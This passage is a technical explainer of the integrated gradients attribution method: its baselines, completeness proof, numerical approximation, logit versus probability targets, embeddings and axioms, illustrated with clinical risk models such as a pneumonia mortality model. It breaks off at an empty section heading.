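# Integrated gradients: how it explains neural network predictions, where it misleads, and its use in auditing clinical models

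## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood pressure reading) a number for its share of one prediction, measured relative to a reference input that the user picks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, researchers at Google, introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). One of their first examples was a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

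Hospitals want such explanations because clinicians have to defend decisions informed by clinical risk models, which estimate a patient's probability of an outcome such as death or kidney failure. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) argue in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* that clinicians should be able to understand a model's suggestion and justify their own decision to colleagues and patients, whether or not a law obliges them to. Regulators also have reasons to want explanations, though none of the documents cited here prescribes a technique. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software that advises clinicians avoids regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, they can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*,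 from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, says that knowing how a device works helps people find errors and bias. In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act (European Commission text) obliges makers of high-risk systems to let users interpret the output. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this obligation applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

### Networks, scores and slopes

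For the purpose of explaining a prediction, a trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score. It computes the score in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it, often one that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are set during training and stay fixed while the prediction is being explained.

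Some inputs, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel, are already numbers. Others, such as diagnosis codes and words, are not, so the network represents each one as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which training adjusts along with the weights.

At the other end, a network that estimates a risk usually computes an unbounded score first, the *logit*, and then squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

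probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a logit of −3 to about 5%. Each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting logit. Going from −1 to 0 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. An explanation can divide either the logit or the probability among the inputs, and each input's share will differ between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues define the problem for outputs between 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the whole family of methods, uses the logit when a model chooses among several classes.

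The *gradient* of the network at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. The slope for age is how fast the score would rise per year if age increased by a tiny amount and every other feature stayed the same. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes little compute. The slopes describe the network only at that input, so a patient with other values may have quite different ones.

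### A score that splits cleanly

Dividing a prediction among its inputs is easy when the model is linear. Suppose a risk score adds 0.08 to the logit for each year of age and 0.02 for each mmHg of systolic blood pressure. A 50-year-old reference patient with a pressure of 120 has a logit of −3, and a 70-year-old patient with a pressure of 150 has a logit of −0.8. Age contributes 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 to the difference and blood pressure contributes 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, which add up to the full difference of 2.2.

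The general rule is the coefficient times the difference from the reference. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

contribution of feature i = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the coefficient, xᵢ the patient's value and μᵢ the average value. They fitted a linear model of this kind to data on 25,535 people from a US health survey, to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among its inputs, so under this rule it contributes exactly zero.

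Once the reference is fixed, attribution in this example requires no judgement. Twenty extra years have the same effect at any blood pressure, so the order in which we count the features doesn't matter.

### Bends and interactions

That tidiness disappears as soon as one asks about the probability instead of the logit. The reference patient in the invented example has a risk of 4.7% and the other patient a risk of 31.0%, so there are 26.3 percentage points to explain. Raise the age alone and the risk goes up by 15.0 points. Raise the blood pressure alone and it goes up by 3.6. Between 7 and 8 points belong to neither change by itself. One could change the features in sequence, but then the order matters:

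| Order of change | Share of age | Share of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 15.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Blood pressure first | 22.7 points | 3.6 points |

Both rows account for the whole difference (up to rounding), and nothing in the model justifies preferring one. This ambiguity arises from a single nonlinear step at the end of a linear formula, whereas a neural network has nonlinear steps in every layer.

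Real risks can be nonlinear. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues modelled deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 features for each. Their model gives each feature a curve instead of a coefficient, and the values from these curves add up to the patient's risk score. The curve for age is at about −0.25 for patients under 50, then climbs to about 0.35 at 85 and over. Age therefore adds about 0.6 more to the score of a 90-year-old than to that of a 40-year-old. But the curve is roughly level near 90, so someone who looked only at the gradient there would conclude that age hardly mattered.

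Integrated gradients adds up the slopes all the way from the reference to the patient. A simpler method uses only the slope at the patient, multiplying each feature's value by the network's gradient there. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a reasonable starting point, since in a linear model the slope for a feature is its coefficient, but they reject it because of flat stretches like this one.

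When a single feature's curve bends, one can still read its height at two ages and subtract. Interactions between features are harder to attribute. Caruana and colleagues also let their model include terms that depend on two features jointly, such as age and cancer, and it ended up with 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The height of a joint term belongs to the pair, so dividing it between age and cancer requires a rule from outside the model. With only ten pairs, a person can look at each one on a chart without dividing it. A neural network can combine all 46 features at once, which no such chart can show.

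### Compared with what?

Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution formally. Let F be the network, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input and x′ a second input, the *baseline*. An *attribution* of the prediction F(x) relative to x′ is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ. The definition doesn't specify how to compute these numbers. Most methods also require the numbers to sum to F(x) − F(x′), as the contributions in the linear score did.

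The definition includes a baseline because people assign blame by comparison. Someone who blames ice for a car crash is comparing the icy road with a dry one. Similarly, calling a feature responsible for a prediction means comparing the prediction with what the model would have given without that feature. Most networks have no way to mark a feature as missing. Every input must hold some number, so the user has to choose one to represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text. For patient records, the average patient is a common choice.

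The choice of reference patient can change even the sign of the answer. In the invented linear score, age contributed +1.6 for the patient of 70, relative to a reference patient of 50. If the reference patient is 75 instead, age contributes 0.08 × (−5) = −0.4. Both numbers are correct, and the model and the patient are the same in both cases. The question "How much did this patient's age contribute?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a reference patient.

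An attribution calculated without an explicit baseline still has an implicit one. Practitioners often check a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, which compares the patient with someone whose age and blood pressure are both zero. A zero in a medical record may also be a code instead of a measurement. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means "not measured, or assumed normal".

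When features interact, the baseline also determines how integrated gradients divides credit for the interaction. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The inputs could represent two drugs that do harm only in combination, each coded as 1 if the patient takes it and 0 if not. For a patient on both drugs, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives each drug ½ if the baseline is a patient on neither drug, but gives the first drug 0 and the second 1 if the baseline is a patient already on the first. Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid because they correspond to different comparisons.

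The even split doesn't show whether each drug does harm alone or only in combination, however. A model that averages its inputs, (x₁ + x₂)/2, also gives ½ and ½ for the same patient and baseline, but in that model each drug does half the harm alone, while in the other model neither does any. A doctor who could stop only one of the drugs would want to know which model was in use, and the attributions are the same for both. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

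An image has a number for every pixel, so a list of attributions is too long to be useful. People look instead at a *heatmap*, which shows the attributions as colours over the original image. In the retinal example, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, combined the attributions of each pixel's colour channels, and laid them over a grey copy of the photograph, with green for positive and red for negative. The colour gathered on a few spots that looked like lesions. Because the rims of the lesions were green and their interiors red, the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. When looking at such a picture, it is easy to forget that the colours explain why the network's score differs from its score for a black image, whereas an eye specialist would more likely ask why it differs from the score for a healthy retina.

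### Three questions that one number cannot always answer

People use attributions to try to answer at least three different questions: what the model relied on to make a prediction, what it would output if a feature changed (for instance, if the patient's blood pressure fell), and what causes the disease. A good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another, as in an episode from the 1990s that Caruana and colleagues recount.

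A large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, where 1 means the model assigns a higher risk to every patient who died than to any who survived, and 0.5 is chance. The project also tested a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

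The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if a model that had learned this pattern were used to decide admissions, it would have sent home people who were in great danger without that treatment. The logistic regression had learned it too, but the team could fix that by changing one weight. The neural networks had almost certainly learned it as well. The team could have fixed this in the networks too, but had no way of knowing what else in them needed fixing, so it did not use them on patients.

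Suppose someone computes an attribution for an asthmatic patient, using the same patient without asthma as the baseline, and asthma receives −0.5 on the logit scale. This may be an exactly correct report of what the model relied on, and it is the number an auditor would most want to see.

For the logistic regression, we can also infer from the attribution that changing the record to "no asthma" would raise the logit by 0.5. That inference is unsafe for a neural network when the baseline differs from the patient in many features, because *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a positive attribution does not in general mean that raising the feature raises the output.

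As a claim about asthma and pneumonia, −0.5 is false, and no improvement in the attribution method would make it true, because the error comes from the data, which recorded who died *after* treatment. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers seldom state those assumptions.

People who ask what a model relied on can end up describing the data instead without noticing. Chen and colleagues computed a second set of contributions for their mortality model, using a rule that credits a feature for the information it carries about other features. Body mass index, which the model never used, now received a share because it correlates with features the model did use. They call the two kinds of result "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them depends on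 the purpose. For checking whether a particular model is fit for use, the contributions should be true to the model, so body mass index should get zero.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their own, readable model. Similarly, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, get earlier and more aggressive care. They could not confirm this from the curves, and they proposed investigating further before anyone removed the terms.

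## How does integrated gradients compute an attribution?

Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from the baseline to the patient and records how steeply the score responds to each feature on the way. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline.

The number α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) equals the baseline at α = 0 and the actual input at α = 1. In between, every feature has moved the same fraction of its own distance. If the baseline is the earlier reference patient, aged 50 with a systolic pressure of 120, and the input is the patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150, then at α = 0.5 the network receives an age of 60 and a pressure of 135. All the intermediate inputs lie on a straight line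 between the two patients.

The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to feature i at one such point. Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral of the slope is its average along the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − xᵢ′, is the change in the feature from the baseline to the patient. An attribution is therefore the average slope times the change in the feature. For age, multiplying logits per year by years gives logits. Age in months would get the same attribution, since the slope would be twelve times smaller and the change twelve times larger. A feature with the same value in the patient and the baseline gets exactly zero, however heavily the network relies on it, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters.

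In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to the coefficient times the difference from the reference. An interaction makes the slope vary. Suppose a model computes the logit

F(a, b) = 2a + b + ab

and we want to explain its output for the input (1, 2) relative to the baseline (0, 0). The logit rises from 0 to 6. On the line between the two points, a = α and b = 2α. The slope for a is 2 + b, which equals 2 + 2α on the line, and the slope for b is 1 + a, which equals 1 + α. So

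IG for a = 1 × ∫₀¹ (2 + 2α) dα = 1 × 3 = 3

IG for b = 2 × ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3

The terms 2a and b contribute 2 each. The remaining 2 comes from the interaction ab, which integrated gradients splits equally between the features. If we changed the features one at a time instead, the whole interaction would go to whichever changed last, giving 2 and 4 or the reverse. Multiplying each feature's value by its slope at the input gives 4 and 4, a total that is 2 too high. This simpler method counts the interaction twice because each feature's slope already reflects the full value of the other.

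### Why the attributions add up

The two attributions of 3 add up to the full rise of 6. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*: the attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof takes a few lines. Write the score along the line as a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

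Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes the attribution of one feature. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, applied to a straight line. In the example, g(α) = 4α + 2α² rises from 0 to 6.

The proof uses slopes, and most networks have kinks where no slope exists. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require only that F be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere, which is true of the usual building blocks. *Integrated Gradients*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, includes a tiny network with a kink. For positive inputs, it outputs x₁ − 1 − x₂, or zero if that is negative. On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), the output stays at zero for the first half, where both slopes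 are zero. In the second half, the slopes are 1 and −1. Over the whole line they average ½ and −½, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the network's output of 1.

Completeness constrains only the total, so a method that credited all 6 units in the earlier example to a and none to b would also be complete.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

For an ordinary neural network the integral has no usable closed form, so software computes the gradient at a limited number of points and averages. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the gradient at the far end of each one:

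IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

With two steps in the example, the points are (0.5, 1) and (1, 2). The slopes for a are 3 and 4, which average 3.5, and multiplying by the distance of 1 gives an attribution of 3.5. The slopes for b are 1.5 and 2, which average 1.75, and multiplying by the distance of 2 also gives 3.5. The attributions sum to 7, but the logit rose by only 6, so the completeness gap of 1 shows the numerical error.

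| Steps | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.02 |
| Exact integral | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The estimates are too high because both slopes rise along the line, so the slope at the far end of each step is higher than the average within it. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on this error. For each step, multiply half the rate at which the integrand changes by the square of the step's length, then add the results. With m equal steps, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m. In the example, g′(α) changes at a constant rate of 4, so the bound is 2/m, which is exactly the gap in the table.

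Choosing the points well can greatly reduce the number of gradients needed. A single gradient halfway along the line, at (0.5, 1), has slopes of 3 and 1.5, which give attributions of 3 and 3. This midpoint rule is exact here because both slopes change at a constant rate, so their values at the midpoint equal their averages. By default, Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly. With m points it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly, and with one point it is the same as the midpoint rule.

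Ordinary networks are not polynomials, so even this rule leaves some error. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the error by building a network for graph data, such as molecules, entirely from polynomial operations (*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*). With four blocks of layers, the slopes along the line have degree at most 15, so eight points are enough. In their test, eight points reduced the gap to rounding error. The network's accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of a matched ordinary network on four benchmarks and slightly above it on the fifth. The attributions are guaranteed to be exact only for logits, because turning a logit into a probability is not a polynomial operation.

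For any other network, the original procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain and the baseline.
2. Choose a number of steps m. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually bring the result within 5%.
3. Build the m intermediate inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.
4. Run each one through the network and compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every feature.
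5. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
6. Multiply each average by xᵢ − xᵢ′.
7. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap exceeds 5%, increase m and repeat.

Explaining each prediction takes m forward and backward passes. This number does not grow with the number of features, because one backward pass computes the slopes for all of them at a point. Software can process many points in parallel.

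### How many steps are enough?

The number of steps needed depends on how sharply the slopes change along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they described as highly nonlinear. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, recovered 99.42% of a change in forecast temperature with four steps. But the gap at four steps varied considerably, so the paper suggests eight where the hardware allows.

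Language models tend to need more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the completeness gap stabilized at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model needed more, so the paper used 1,000 for it. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. Captum defaults to 50 steps, as does PyHealth, a library for models of health records. Some code examples in PyHealth's documentation use only five. Captum can also return the completeness gap, but PyHealth returns only the attributions, so its users have to calculate the gap themselves.

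Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of g′(α), the slope of the total score. The gap is therefore a good check on the total, but errors in individual features can cancel. For example, if F = a² − b² and both features go from 0 to 1, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with a single step gives 2 and −2, twice the correct values, yet the gap is zero. A percentage check would be undefined here because the input and baseline have the same score.

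A second run with more steps can catch such errors. *GNN-VIEW* also reports the correlation between the attributions from m steps and those from 2m. In the example, that correlation would be perfect, since two steps give 1.5 and −1.5, so comparing the values themselves is safer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested a related method that divides an image network's output among 16,384 routes through the network. The completeness gap was below 1% of the change in output even at the smallest number of steps. The paper also compared the size and ranking of the contributions with those at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the overlap among the top-ranked routes exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

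Extra steps remove only numerical error. If the network's slopes are erratic along the line, a precise integral includes that noise too.

### Logit or probability?

The formula works for any output that has slopes, including both the logit and the probability of a clinical risk model.

Suppose a linear logit rises from −3 at the baseline to 1 for the patient, with one feature contributing 3 and another contributing 1. The probability then rises by 0.684, from 0.047 to 0.731. Integrated gradients splits that rise into 0.513 and 0.171. The ratio is still 3 to 1 because, at every point on the line from the baseline to the patient, the slope of the probability p is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p), which is the same for all features. For the 70-year-old patient whose risk was 26.3 percentage points above the reference, the method gives 19.1 points to age and 7.2 to blood pressure. Each number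 lies between the share that feature received when it was changed first and the share it received when it was changed second.

The ratio stays the same only because the logit is linear. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a probability of 50% and almost vanishes near 0% and 100%, so the parts of the line where the probability is near either extreme add little to attributions on the probability scale. For example, if the logit is F = 4a + 4b² and both features again go from 0 to 1, each feature gets 4 on the logit scale, but on the probability scale a gets 0.35 and b only 0.15. This is because the probability has already reached 0.95 halfway along the line, when a has had half of its effect on the logit and b only a quarter.

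Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, explain the logit rather than the probability because the conversion to a probability flattens out, which shrinks the gradients. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents a rival method called DeepLIFT, gives a second argument for using the logit. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero for both. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets all of the 0.5 increase. If x₂ is also 50, x₁ gets only 0.25, although it still adds 50 to the logit. A feature's attribution on the probability scale therefore depends on the patient's other features, which makes it harder to compare patients.

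Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities to logits. Their argument concerns networks that choose among several classes, which compute one logit per class and convert them all into probabilities together. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. Two networks can therefore produce identical probabilities from different logits, and so have different logit attributions. Lerma and Lucas also note that flat stretches harm integrated gradients less than methods that use a single gradient.

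This objection doesn't affect a risk model with one logit, because the probability determines the logit completely. With several classes, one can explain the difference between two logits, which cancels any amount added to both. *Beyond Attention* (2026) explains the disease logit minus the healthy logit in a model that uses data on a person's microbes to tell inflammatory bowel disease from health. A positive attribution therefore counts towards disease.

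The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability matters more in some settings than in others. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words that determined a text's label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. In one test, they used the language network BERT on a dataset of toxic comments. With a placeholder for hidden words as the baseline, integrated gradients ranked the planted word first in 69% of the texts when explaining the logit and in 27% when explaining the probability. With an all-zero baseline, the percentage was the same for both.

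For an audit, the logit is usually the better target because it still changes noticeably with the evidence when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A clinician explaining a 31% risk to a patient may prefer attributions in percentage points. Anyone who publishes attributions needs to say which scale they used.

### Words and diagnosis codes

Diagnosis codes, unlike ages, have no intermediate values. In an example from PyHealth's documentation, type 2 diabetes is stored as 245 and an empty slot as 0. A quarter of the way from 0 to 245 is 61.25, for which the network has no embedding. Rounding to 61 would not help, because the numbering is arbitrary and code 61 could be any diagnosis.

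The remedy is to start one layer further in. The network first looks up the embedding of each code, and the software then treats the embeddings as the input. It moves in a straight line from a baseline embedding e′ to the code's embedding e, applies the formula to each dimension d of the embedding, and adds up the results:

attribution of the code = Σ_d (e_d − e_d′) × (average gradient for dimension d)

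Suppose a code's embedding has two dimensions with the values 0.4 and −0.2, the baseline is all zeros, and the average gradients are 3 and 1. The dimensions contribute 1.2 and −0.2, so the code's attribution is their sum, 1.0. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the same method for words. The sum is the number to show because a single dimension has no clinical meaning. Summing also preserves completeness, since every dimension of every code enters the total exactly once. Adding absolute values, as some researchers do to summarise plain gradients, would discard the sign and break completeness.

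The baseline can be an embedding other than all zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of a mask token, because its model learned in training to treat this token as carrying no information about the missing word. With any baseline, the points between it and the code's embedding don't correspond to real diagnoses.

A patient's record shows both that someone ordered a laboratory test and what the result was. The model in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) has one embedding for the test and another for the percentile of the result. The paper computes attributions on the two combined, so each test gets a single number. If doctors order a test mainly for very sick patients, a high attribution could reflect an abnormal result or only the decision to order the test.

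*Beyond Attention* computes separate attributions for such parts. Its model has one embedding for a microbe's species and another for its abundance, and adds the two before processing them further. The software moves both embeddings along their lines at the same time and computes an attribution for each. Since the network uses only their sum, both have the same gradients, and their attributions add up to the combined embedding's attribution. A clinical model that adds its test and result embeddings could separate the effect of ordering a test from the effect of its result in the same way, without any extra passes through the network.

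## What do sensitivity and implementation invariance require?

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their formula with axioms, properties they think every attribution method should have. They chose this approach because they could not determine by experiment which method was right. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops. But the score could drop simply because the altered images may look unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. That test penalises a network for using the background, which is sometimes informative. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that distinguished whether a strange result came from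 the altered data, a bad model or a bad attribution method.

Axioms avoid this difficulty because one can prove that a method satisfies them for any network or dataset. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree about a prediction, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. A proof establishes only that a method has a property, so someone still has to argue that the property is worth having.

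### Sensitivity

An attribution method satisfies *sensitivity* if it gives a feature a non-zero attribution whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different predictions. If two patient records are identical except for age, and a model assigns them different risks, only age can account for the difference, so age should get a non-zero attribution.

Gradients fail this test. Let ReLU(z) be the function that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider a network with one input:

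f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the input is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives x no credit. This problem is called *saturation*, and it occurs when the input lies in a region where the output is flat. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, which includes the part where the output was rising. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, the full rise.

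Two older methods for image networks, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, also give x zero. Both send a signal backwards through the network, much as the gradient calculation does, but they have different rules for when a ReLU blocks the signal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* sets out the rules:

| Method | A ReLU blocks the backward signal if |
|---|---|
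| Gradient | the ReLU's own input was negative |
| Deconvolution | the signal is negative |
| Guided backpropagation | either is negative |

In the network above, the ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, so the signal propagated back to it is −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block this signal. They would do so even at x = 0.5, where the output is still rising with a gradient of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say both methods fail because ReLUs are switched off at the input, but that explanation fits only guided backpropagation. Because both methods discard negative signals, they can also overlook features that lower the score, such as protective factors in a clinical risk model.

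### Implementation invariance

Two networks are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. A method satisfies *implementation invariance* if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for wanting implementation invariance. First, attribution means dividing credit for the output among the inputs, and that definition doesn't refer to anything between them. Second, a network often has more weights than it needs, so training can arrive at different sets of weights for the same function, depending on the random starting values. It would be odd if the explanation of a patient's risk depended on those values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) similarly warns that without this axiom, attributions may carry information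 about the network's architecture. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because a function's slopes don't depend on how a network computes it.

To show that other methods violate the axiom, Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the first ReLU or before it. When x₁ is at least 1, both calculations give the same result. When x₁ is smaller, the value inside the outer ReLU is never positive, so both networks output 0. They are therefore functionally equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues compare three methods at the input (3, 1), where the output is 1. Two of the methods use a baseline, which is set to (0, 0).

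| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each unit changes. It then replaces each ReLU's slope in the gradient calculation with a ratio, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In network A, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. This ratio applies to both features, so x₁ gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets −1 × ½ = −0.5. In network B, the first ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so the ratio is ⅔, and it applies only to x₁. The outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, so x₁ gets 3 × ⅔ = 2 and x₂ gets −1.

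Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. In the basic version, each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its value. In network A, the features contribute 3 and −1 to the value inside the outer ReLU. These sum to 2, so the score of 1 splits into 3/2 and −1/2. In network B, the contributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the score splits into 2 and −1.

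This calculation leaves out the constant −1. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) shows that the shares then add up to the score, which is why one might leave it out. If the constant also gets a share, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets −1 in both networks A and B, the same as multiplying each value by its gradient. But the features' shares then sum to 2, although the output is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule. For true slopes, multiplying the slopes along each route from a feature to the output and adding the results gives the same answer however the calculation is divided into steps. Ratios of finite changes have this property when every step has a single input, because the intermediate changes cancel, but not in general. The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues print to illustrate the failure involves only single-input steps, so its two sides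 are in fact equal. The failure arises when several features feed into one unit. The ratio of ½ in network A reflects the combined change in both features, yet DeepLIFT applies it to each separately. DeepLIFT's own chain rule for such ratios guarantees the right total, but the split between features depends on the order of operations. Its attributions sum to 1 in both networks, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

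Multiplication causes the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A version of LRP designed for transformers splits the score of a product equally between its two factors, so the features get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each feature 8 in both cases.

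Then You and colleagues built two networks for recognising handwritten digits, with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. The correlation between the two networks' attributions was 0.79 for LRP and 1.0 for integrated gradients.

### Dummy, linearity, completeness and symmetry

Sundararajan and colleagues add four more axioms and use them to argue that integrated gradients stands out among path methods, though later work disputes this. They call the first axiom sensitivity(b), to pair it with the sensitivity axiom above, but its older name is *dummy*.

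| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature on which the function never depends gets zero. | If F(a, b) = 2a, then b gets zero. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. | If age gets 1.0 in one model and 0.6 in another, it gets 0.8 in their average. |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). | If the logit rises from −3 to −0.8, they sum to 2.2. |
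| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | If F(a, b) = ab and both go from 0 to 1, a and b get the same. |

Integrated gradients satisfies all four. If the function never depends on a feature, the slope for that feature is zero along the whole line, so its attribution is zero. The slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, which gives linearity. The earlier proof covers completeness. For symmetry, two interchangeable features that start equal and end equal stay equal at every point on a straight line, so their slopes are equal.

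Some axioms matter more than others, depending on the purpose. Completeness makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most useful when people use the model's score as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. The same applies to clinical risk models. Symmetry is easier to give up. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) deliberately violates it by moving from the baseline to a person's genotype along a path based on the genotypes in a cohort. Two genetic variants with equal effects can get different attributions because the path reflects how variants occur together in that cohort and so changes them at different points.

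### When completeness implies sensitivity

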